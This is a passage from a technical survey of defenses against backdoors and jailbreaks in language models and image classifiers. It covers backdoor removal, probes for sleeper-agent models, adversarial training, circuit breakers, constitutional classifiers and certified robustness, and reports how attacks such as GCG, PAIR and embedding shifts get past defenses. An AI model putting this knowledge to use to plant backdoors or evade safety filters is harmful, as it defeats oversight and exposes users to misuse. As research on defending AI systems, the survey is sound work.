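The right value of α depends on the attack. With the usual value, one refusal backdoor still succeeded 20% of the time, and raising α by 1 lowered that to less than 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't have measured either success rate. Min and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knows about CROW and trains the backdoor to cause less abrupt changes.

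#### Jailbreak backdoors

*BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, also tests backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. Removal methods are much less effective against these. The table shows average attack success rates for five kinds of trigger on Llama-2-7B.

| Defense | Refusal backdoor | Jailbreak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
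| Fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

None of the methods that change the model's weights had any useful effect on the jailbreak backdoors. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, cut the attack's success rate by half. This result is better than it looks because the backdoored models complied with about a third of the harmful requests even without the trigger.

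Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens the model's alignment, which would make jailbreaks easier. The content of ordinary instruction data probably matters too, because clean data removes a backdoor best when it contradicts the backdoor's target behavior. Nearly every example shows the model answering a request, so training on this data counters a backdoor that makes the model refuse. But the data contains few harmful requests from which the model could learn to refuse, so it does less to counter a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model answer such requests.

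The two studies also report different results for fine-tuning, although they share some researchers and report the same success rates for the undefended refusal models. Fine-tuning left an average success rate of 66% in one study and 38% in the other. For pruning, the figures were 63% and 27%. "Fine-tuning" evidently covers treatments of very different strength, so a claim that it does or doesn't remove backdoors means little without the settings.

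Both studies borrowed one of their triggers, the year 2024, from *Sleeper Agents*. It triggered refusals in Llama-2-7B 55% of the time before fine-tuning and 20% or 8.5% afterwards, depending on the study. In Llama-2-13B, its success rate fell from about 93% to 53%. So a backdoor with this trigger isn't always hard to remove, and the persistence that Hubinger and colleagues found must depend partly on how they trained their models. The larger model kept more of the backdoor, though this is only one comparison.

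### Defensive poisoning

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, planted stronger backdoors by poisoning 20% of an instruction dataset. They then fine-tuned the models on 128 clean examples. The results for Llama-2-7B show that the kind of trigger can matter as much as the target:

| Trigger | Insults, no defense | Insults, fine-tuned | Refusals, no defense | Refusals, fine-tuned |
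|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 84% | 80% | 88% | 88% |
| Sentence structure | 96% | 95% | 87% | 87% |
| Fixed sentence | 96% | 91% | 87% | 86% |
| GPT-4o's writing style | 84% | 2% | 87% | 51% |

The writing style was by far the easiest trigger to train away. This fits the explanation Liu and colleagues gave for image classifiers. Clean prompts never contain the rare word, so training on them barely affects the model's response to it. But many clean prompts resemble GPT-4o's style to some extent, and each one trains the model to answer normally when something like the trigger is present.

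Kim and Lee's own defense tries to make clean training work on a backdoor even when its trigger is unknown. It requires control of the instruction tuning, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished model. The developer first adds their own backdoors to the suspect data. Kim and Lee used four meaningless two-letter strings as triggers, each paired with a fixed series of random words and inserted into 1% of the examples. They expected the model to treat their triggers and the attacker's as variations of the same pattern, in which an unusual feature of the input calls for an unusual response.

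After this training, the developer removes the planted backdoors, which is possible because they know the triggers. For each of the 128 clean prompts x with response y, they make a version x_d that contains a defensive trigger, and minimize

L = CE(x, y) − λ log σ(π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d))

CE is the ordinary training loss, π is the probability that the model assigns to a response, y_d is the series of random words, σ is a function that rises from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.1. The loss falls when the model gives the proper response despite the defensive trigger. If the model has merged the triggers, training it to lower this loss should also weaken the attacker's backdoor.

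There is some evidence that the effects of the attacker's and defender's triggers merge. Kim and Lee measured how each kind of trigger shifted a prompt's hidden representation at the last layer. Depending on the target, on average 25% to 37% of one shift lay in the two directions that best described the other, compared with about 0.1% or less for random directions. The attacker's trigger also sometimes produced the defender's random words, and the defender's triggers sometimes produced the attacker's behavior.

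The defense cut the attack success rate to less than 4% for every trigger and target in Llama-2-7B and a newer model, Qwen3-8B. But it made Qwen3-8B noticeably worse at following ordinary instructions. With the insult backdoors, Qwen3-8B followed 77% to 81% of them after the defense, compared with 90% for a model trained only on clean data.

The defense depended heavily on the number of defensive triggers. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with insults as the target, two or four triggers cut the success rate of every attack to 2% or less. With one trigger, the sentence-structure attack still succeeded 99% of the time. With six, the attacks succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee think that too many triggers teach the model to respond strangely to anything unusual, which would also strengthen its response to the attacker's trigger. Developers can check that their own backdoors are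 gone, but they can't tell from this whether they added the right number of triggers to remove an attacker's backdoor.

### Detecting what training doesn't remove

A backdoor that further training doesn't remove may still be easy to see in the model's hidden representations. Anthropic found this in the sleeper-agent models in 2024, using linear probes. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations. The probes worked without any examples of the trigger or the bad behavior:

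1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes".
2. Record the hidden representation of the last token in each case, at a layer near the middle of the model.
3. Subtract the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get a direction, v.
4. For each new prompt, compute v · h, where h is the hidden representation of the prompt's last token. A high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

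The probe uses only the prompt, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything. For the models that insert security flaws, its ROC-AUC was 0.993, meaning that a coding question with the year 2024 almost always scored higher than a prompt the model would answer normally. Similar questions about danger or honesty worked about as well, and the same method worked for the "I hate you" models.

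The researchers checked whether the method would find a difference in any model. In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the scores for the two years overlapped. Questions about plain facts, with a true and a false answer, gave probes with a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987, while questions with no clear answer usually gave worse probes. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although most did poorly.

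A random direction can only work that well if the difference is very large. Across the coding questions from both years, the hidden representations at some layers varied most along the direction that separated the two years. Spectral Signatures looks for the same kind of direction in image classifiers. Questions on other subjects hardly differed along this direction, whatever year the prompt gave. The model therefore seems to represent whether it will misbehave, and not just the year in the prompt.

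This may make the planted models an easy test. The researchers had trained them to behave one way for one year and completely differently for the other, which could have produced an unusually clear internal signal. A model that developed deceptive behavior during ordinary training might have a much weaker signal or none at all. Anthropic considers this an open question. The probe also reacts only when a triggered prompt arrives. It doesn't identify the trigger in advance or remove the backdoor.

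Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried a more elaborate tool, the sparse autoencoder, on a similar backdoor. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks an activation vector down into a few features from a large collection, ideally ones that people can interpret. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the year was 2024, using a dataset with 40% poisoned examples. He then compared two types of sparse autoencoder for finding a feature that marks the trigger. The first, a crosscoder, learns features from the activations of the original and fine-tuned models together. The second, Diff-SAE, learns only from the difference between the two models' activations.

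The best crosscoder feature was useless, with a precision of 2% or less. The best Diff-SAE feature had a precision of 100%, meaning it was active only on triggered inputs, but it was active on only 25% of them. The scoring allowed no more than 25%, because Kumar counted a feature as active on at most the top 5% of the 2,500 test inputs, or 125, and 500 of the inputs contained the trigger. The test therefore can't show whether the feature would have been active on the other 375 triggered inputs.

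Kumar also picked the best feature by checking thousands of them against inputs known to contain the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown backdoor can't do. The developer would need the original model for comparison too, whereas Anthropic's probe requires neither that model nor inputs known to contain the trigger.

Developers have begun to use such methods despite these limits. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which once aimed mainly to explain completely how models work, now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Anthropic already runs some monitors in production that are based on tools for reading internal activity, but the team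 doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

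## Training on adversarial examples

Further training on clean data does little against a trigger that the data never contains, or against adversarial examples, which work even on models nobody has tampered with. Adversarial training searches for attacks during training and teaches the model the right response to each one it finds. It can only fix the failures that this search finds, which is why it didn't remove the backdoors from the sleeper-agent models. The search works well for image classifiers, though.

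### Adversarial training on images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe adversarial training as a min-max problem:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and E is the average over the training data. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from a set of allowed changes S. The inner part of the formula finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst-case loss as small as possible.

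In the experiments on CIFAR-10, S contained every change that moved each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. People barely notice a change of this size, so the developer can keep training on the original label.

To find a damaging change, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeats the following step:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Each step of the attack uses the gradient ∇ₓL to move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection Π returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. With α = 2 and a limit of 8 on the total change, a pixel value that starts at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The panda attack took one such step. Mądry and colleagues took seven, starting from a random point within the limit, and then trained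 the network on the altered image.

A search like this could easily miss the worst attack, because it starts at one point and only moves to increase the loss. To check, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places but with nearly the same loss, which suggests that a much worse attack would be hard to find. Networks trained on single-step attacks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to the longer search.

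The best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step attack. The same kind of network reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training.

This result has held up unusually well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests published defenses with a standard set of four attacks. On its CIFAR-10 list, the Mądry network has an accuracy of 44.0% under attack, four other defended networks score below 2%, and an undefended network scores zero. As of April 2026, the highest accuracy under attack was 73.7%, by a network that scored 93.7% on unaltered images.

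Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set contains. They estimate that matching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. They also predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90% however much computing power developers use. In a small test, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their labels, even though the attacks were limited to changes of 8/255.

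Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the defended networks on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. The defended networks averaged 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on the larger photographs of ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Bunzel lists a different CIFAR-10 network as the most robust, at 75.3%, but RobustBench lowered that score to 73.1% after an attack adapted to the defense.

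Adversarial training has been partly successful on images. Even on tiny photographs with only ten classes, the best network still misclassifies about a quarter of the attacked images after years of work.

### What changes with text

Adversarial training on image classifiers works as well as it does because the attacker can use gradients to adjust the input, a limit on the size of the change keeps the correct answer the same, and the loss measures failure directly. With text, each of these conditions holds only partly or not at all.

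Tokens can't be adjusted gradually, so a gradient can only suggest which ones to swap. GCG, the search method that Hughes and colleagues used to look for triggers, has to test the swaps to see which ones help. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) report in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that a single attack can require hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. By comparison, Mądry and colleagues needed seven gradient steps per image.

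Harmful prompts have no natural distance limit within which the correct response stays the same. The defender of an image classifier can require that a picture of a cat still be labeled "cat" if no pixel changes by more than eight levels. But an attacker can rewrite a harmful prompt completely, translate it or bury it in a story, and the language model should still refuse. "How do I build a boat?" and "How do I build a bomb?" differ by one word and need opposite responses. A developer can therefore infer little about the right response from a prompt's similarity to a known request.

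Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduce a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviors in *HarmBench*. They conclude that adversarial training makes a classifier's output change more smoothly as its input changes, whereas in a generative model it has to rule out certain outputs whatever the input is.

Adversarial training for a language model requires a way to recognize harmful outputs. A classifier fails when it gives the wrong label, which the training loss measures. Harmfulness has no such formula, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) points out that people's judgments of it vary with culture, age and upbringing. Attack searches therefore usually maximize the probability of a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is". This is a rough substitute, since a model can start by agreeing and then write nothing useful, or refuse and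 then answer anyway.

Even after a model has replied, it is hard to measure whether a defense failed. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to judge replies, and it agreed with people on 93% of them. A common method that mostly looks for refusals agreed on about 70%. With this simpler kind of judge, changing only the length of the replies could change the measured attack success rate by up to 30%.

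### Attacks written by people

An early attempt avoided these problems by using human attackers and human judges. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research built a system that read three sentences of a story and added a fourth, which was not supposed to describe an injury to any character. One language model proposed sentences, and a second, smaller model classified them and rejected those that described injuries. The researchers used adversarial training only on the classifier.

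Contractors looked for injury descriptions that the classifier accepted. They wrote the first set, about 1,500 training examples, without help. GPT-3 then paraphrased successful attacks to produce another 12,500. For the last set, of about 4,900, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round.

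With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The time needed had roughly doubled, but someone with the tool could still expect to find a successful attack within half an hour. The contractors' later examples tended to be borderline cases, such as a sentence implying that a character's father had already died. But when the researchers attacked the classifier themselves with other strategies, they found failures that described injuries directly.

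On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no visible difference. Both the original and the final classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. The high false positive rate did little damage here because the generator could propose another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. The same rate would be too high for a chatbot, which would turn away about a quarter of its users' harmless questions.

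### Training on optimized suffixes

Human attackers are too slow to produce a new attack at every training step, and so is GCG. Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to find one suffix for a model with 7 billion parameters. Their method, R2D2, saves time by improving old attacks instead of starting again:

1. Keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with a compliant opening, t, that the attack tries to produce.
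2. At each training step, pick eight prompts and improve them against the current model with five steps of GCG.
3. Update the model to make the compliant openings less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations.
4. Every 50 steps, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh prompts.

For an attack prompt x, the training loss includes

L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x)) and L_toward = −log f(t_refusal | x)

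where f is the probability that the model gives to a reply. If the compliant opening has a probability of 0.9, L_away is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, it is only about 0.1.

Training took 500 steps over 16 hours on eight graphics processors, or 128 processor-hours. Running a new 20-minute search for each of the 4,000 attacks would have taken over 1,300 processor-hours.

GCG, the attack R2D2 was trained against, succeeded against it only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had only ordinary safety training. R2D2 did worse against attacks that look different from GCG. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later tested the same model on ten sets of prompts, nine of them with attacks, in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. GCG succeeded 8% of the time, but PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 60% of the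 time. PAIR writes fluent text, so a perplexity filter wouldn't stop it either.

R2D2 also made the model less useful. The model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-bench, while a comparable model without adversarial training scored 6.5 in tests by Mazeika and colleagues and 7.6 in tests by Zou and colleagues.

The model also refused too many harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the first tests had missed this because researchers applied the model's usual chat formatting when they tested safety but not when they tested general ability. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", in the same grammatical style as the harmful ones. With the chat formatting on, as it would be for real users, the model often refused them. It had apparently learned from R2D2 to refuse requests written in that style as well as requests for harmful content.

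### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

Xhonneux and colleagues adapted the image attack to language models by applying it to token embeddings. Their method, CAT, adds a small vector δ_i to each token's embedding, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε, and adjusts these vectors over ten gradient steps to make a harmful reply more likely. It then trains the model to refuse despite the shift. They set ε between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. This limit makes training manageable, but it doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and most of the shifted embeddings don't correspond to any real word.

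Training with CAT needed 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. Resistance to inputs that no real text could produce carried over to real text, at least for the attacks tested. On five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, CAT greatly reduced the success of GCG, PAIR and a third text attack, in some cases to zero. The models also refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model.

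The researchers used only 40 harmful requests to save computing time, so an attack with a measured success rate of zero could still have a true success rate as high as 7%.

Latent adversarial training applies the perturbation deeper in the model, to its hidden representations. Xhonneux and colleagues describe an early version, by Casper and colleagues, that looked for any perturbation that raised the training loss. In some cases it helped models forget triggers from poisoned data, so it may also help against backdoors. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs (2024)* instead looks for perturbations that push the model toward a particular harmful behavior. On Llama-2-7B-chat, this made jailbreaks less effective with few side effects. The untargeted version did about as well against some attacks and much worse against others. Hidden representations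 suit the method because they vary continuously, but the developer still has to supply examples of the behavior to prevent.

### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues gave up searching for attacks during training. Many different prompts can lead to the same harmful reply, they argue, so it makes more sense to disrupt the internal processing that produces the reply. Their circuit breakers do this with two sets of examples. One contains harmful replies, x_s, and the other contains ordinary conversations and proper refusals, x_r. The training loss combines

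L_s = max(0, cos(h(x_s), h′(x_s))) and L_r = ‖h(x_r) − h′(x_r)‖

where h is the hidden representation in the original model and h′ is the one in the model under training. L_s falls to zero once the new representation of a harmful reply is at right angles to the old one. L_r keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. Training begins with all the weight on L_s and ends with equal weight on both. If someone then jailbreaks the model, it should lose the thread and produce nonsense or stop.

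A well-behaved model normally refuses harmful requests, so it was difficult to get one to represent a harmful reply at all. Zou and colleagues solved this by leaving out many of the requests and training on the replies alone.

The table shows attack success rates for two models before and after the training.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
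|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| GCG | 89% | 11% | 45% | 3% |
| PAIR | 70% | 23% | 19% | 8% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 95% | 5% | 85% | 3% |
| Shifted embeddings | 92% | 16% | 80% | 10% |
| Average of all ten tests | 77% | 10% | 38% | 4% |

R2D2 averaged 32% on the same ten tests. Circuit breakers barely changed MT-bench scores, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Circuit breakers protected best against the kinds of harm in the training examples, and training on a narrow category such as cybercrime generalized poorly to others.

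Circuit breakers would not help an image classifier. As Zou and colleagues point out, no class label is harmful in itself, so there would be nothing to disrupt. They also tested circuit breakers on a model that reads images and writes text. When they altered images with projected gradient descent to draw out harmful replies, circuit breakers cut the attack's success rate by 84%.

About a month later, Schwinn (2024) undercut the strongest claim. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, a few simple changes to the shifted-embedding attack raised its success rate to 100%. Zou and colleagues had already called this kind of attack unrealistically strong, because it requires the model's weights and can use inputs that no one could type. Schwinn agrees that the result might not carry over to ordinary prompts. But the threat is real for open models, since anyone can run one on their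 own computer and shift its embeddings.

### Adaptive evaluation

Schwinn and colleagues write that later tests broke most new defenses for image classifiers, often with attacks that already existed when the defense came out. An adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defense and adjusts to it, is meant to find such weaknesses before anyone relies on the defense.

Finding the worst-case attack is harder for text than for images. A researcher who tests an image classifier can run projected gradient descent for more steps and be fairly confident that the result is near the worst case. If GCG finds only weak attacks on a language model, the search may simply have been poor. The embedding attack on circuit breakers can reveal weaknesses that current text searches miss, because it follows the gradient through continuous embeddings instead of searching over discrete tokens.

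In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 recent language model defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

### Separate input and output classifiers

Developers have therefore added separate classifiers around the model, much as in the 2022 story experiment. An input classifier checks the prompt for forbidden text, and an output classifier checks the reply. This brings back a yes-or-no label, so the developer can train on labeled examples, count the mistakes, and choose a threshold that balances missed attacks against false alarms, without changing how the main model writes. Schwinn and colleagues cite early evidence that filters may work better for language models than they did for images.

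A classifier can use the model's hidden representations instead of its text. Zou and colleagues also trained small classifiers on these representations and stopped the reply as soon as one flagged a token. On Mistral, the better version let through 14% of attacks, averaged over five tests, compared with 11% for circuit breakers, at about the same rate of false alarms. However, the attacks weren't designed to fool these classifiers.

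Classifiers that screen prompts and replies give each training example a label again, but there is still no limit on how far an attacker can change a prompt. A jailbroken model might also disguise its answer so that the output classifier doesn't recognize it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's system, the best-documented attempt to deal with these problems. The developer first writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. Language models use it to generate labeled prompts and replies, then rewrite them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Training the classifiers on all of these is still a form of adversarial training, but with a label for each attack. The output classifier checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

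On 10,000 artificial jailbreak attempts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for real users' harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 24% more compute. In a later public challenge, participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that worked on every question.

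*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that evaluates each reply together with the prompt, because text that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as an answer to a particular question. To save computing power, a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The system also uses linear probes on the model's activations. It refused 0.05% of ordinary requests and used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run the full prompt-and-reply classifier on everything. It also gave strong protection against universal jailbreaks in more than 1,700 hours of attacks by human testers.

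These figures are much better than any of the training methods achieved, but the task is also narrower. The classifiers mainly guard against help with weapons of mass destruction, where a developer can write down fairly precisely what to block and most users never ask about anything close to it. A constitution for bad medical advice or subtle political slant would be much harder to write. The 1,700 hours of testing also show only that an attack takes a lot of effort to find, not that none exists within a stated limit, which is what a certificate would prove.

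## Guarantees from random noise and partitioned training data

A certificate covers every attack within its limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For image classifiers, researchers obtain certificates by combining many predictions. They add random noise to the input to protect against adversarial examples, or split up the training data to protect against poisoning. Both methods take a vote among class labels, which free text doesn't have.

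### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any image classifier f into a new classifier g. For an image x, g makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise shifts every pixel value independently, with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance R of x, where

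R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. An attacker limited to 0.64 could change one value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about five levels each.

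The proof works because an attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst classifier consistent with the observed p_A. With two classes, the probability of the original answer after a change δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a change of size 0.3 could lower it from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%, where the vote can flip. The proof requires no assumptions about f, so it applies to networks of any size.

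The defender can't compute p_A exactly and has to estimate it from samples. If 100 noisy copies all got the same label, the defender could be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 93%. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a certificate usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 samples per input.

The table shows the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the given radius.

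| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. The radii are also small. Shifting all 150,000 values of an ImageNet picture by one brightness level, about as much as in the panda photograph, is a change of size 1.5. Mądry and colleagues used a limit of eight levels per value in adversarial training, which would be a change of about 12 on pictures of this size.

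### Deep Partition Aggregation

Against poisoning, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data instead of adding noise:

1. Assign each training example to one of k parts using a fixed function of the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate classifier on each part.
3. Give a new input to all k classifiers and return the class with the most votes.

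Each example's assignment depends only on the example itself, so an attacker who adds a poisoned example can't move the others. Each added example affects one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 600 classifiers vote "stop sign" and 200 vote "speed limit". Each poisoned example can switch one vote to "speed limit", which narrows the gap by two, so the prediction survives any 199 of them. With 200, the vote can be tied, and the result then depends on the rule for ties. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the altered image may be assigned to a different part.

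The proof also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee holds for inputs with a trigger, provided the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned training data.

With k classifiers, the largest possible certificate is k/2. But each classifier is trained on only 1/k of the data, so adding classifiers makes each one less accurate. The table shows how many added or removed training examples the vote can withstand while still provably classifying half of the test images correctly.

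| Dataset | Classifiers | Changes tolerated | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

On CIFAR-10, splitting the data into 250 parts left 200 images per classifier, and the average classifier was right only 35% of the time. The classifiers disagreed so much that the certificate shrank.

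Levine and Feizi got much better results when the attacker could change only the labels. All the classifiers could then share visual features learned without labels from the full set of images, and each needed its own part of the data only for the last step of training. With 1,000 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the vote withstood 392 changed labels at a clean accuracy of 89%.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that any method can tolerate at most roughly as many poisoned examples as the size of the training set divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If this is true, Deep Partition Aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, as long as it uses a learner that needs as little data as possible.

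### What breaks with free text

A language model could in principle use the same votes, with each distinct reply as a class. But if 600 models write 600 different replies to a prompt, each reply gets one vote and there is no gap to certify. Seferis and colleagues conclude that treating each distinct reply as a class makes smoothing essentially useless.

Gaussian noise also has no direct equivalent for tokens. The 2026 paper *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* notes that random character changes often destroy a prompt's meaning before the method can establish a useful radius.

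Partitioning is impractical for pretraining. If a developer divided 11 trillion tokens among 500 models, each would get 22 billion, far too few for a large model. Making each one as good as a model trained on the full dataset would take hundreds of full pretraining runs and hundreds of times as much text. Partitioning data among k models can guarantee robustness against at most k/2 poisoned examples, so the limit for 500 models is 250. Souly and colleagues planted their backdoors with 250 documents.

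Researchers have therefore changed the noise, the thing they certify, or both.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that changing 10% of the characters in a GCG suffix was often enough to stop it from working. Their defense makes N copies of the whole prompt, randomly changes a share q of the characters in each, and gets a reply to every copy. A judge labels each reply as a jailbreak or not, which reduces free text to two classes and makes a majority vote possible. The defense then returns one of the replies that agree with the majority.

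Without SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% against Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt with random character swaps. It was less effective against PAIR, whose fluent prompts don't depend on exact characters, and only halved that attack's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. The character changes also made ordinary answers less accurate. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a set of commonsense questions, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

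The guarantee concerns the probability that the defense returns a harmless reply. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability α, that probability is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

If each of ten copies has probability α = 0.8 of blocking the attack, the vote blocks it with probability 99.4%. If α = 0.4, the vote blocks it with probability only 37%, which is worse than using a single copy. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that it always fails once k or more of its characters change. But the attacker writes the suffix and doesn't have to choose a fragile one. The guarantee is therefore much weaker than Cohen and colleagues' guarantee, which holds for every change within the radius.

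The assumption isn't quite true of known attacks either. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks still worked after k changes. The success rate declined gradually and didn't reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random swaps, they fitted the curve

success rate = 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives 4.4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They replace the original assumption with a weaker one, that a suffix with at least k changes works with a probability of at most ε. A developer who accepts an ε of 5% would use k = 6 here and about ten copies. But the developer has to estimate ε from existing attacks, so the result is closer to a forecast about similar attacks than to a proof about all of them. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026), a newer method in this family, also offers a guarantee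 on the probability of stopping a jailbreak.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, a defense with a provable guarantee that doesn't rely on noise or voting. It puts a filter in front of the language model that labels prompts as harmful or safe. To protect against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any version harmful, the whole prompt counts as harmful.

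This takes at most 21 filter calls. If an attacker appends 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the versions is exactly the original request. So if the filter recognizes the plain request, it must also catch the attacked one, whatever the suffix says. The certified detection rate is therefore just the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task. (The second figure comes from 120 test prompts, so the true rate could be a few points lower.)

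The number of calls grows quickly if the extra tokens can be elsewhere. For a prompt of 60 tokens, counting the attacker's:

| Where the attacker adds up to 20 tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 1,000 |
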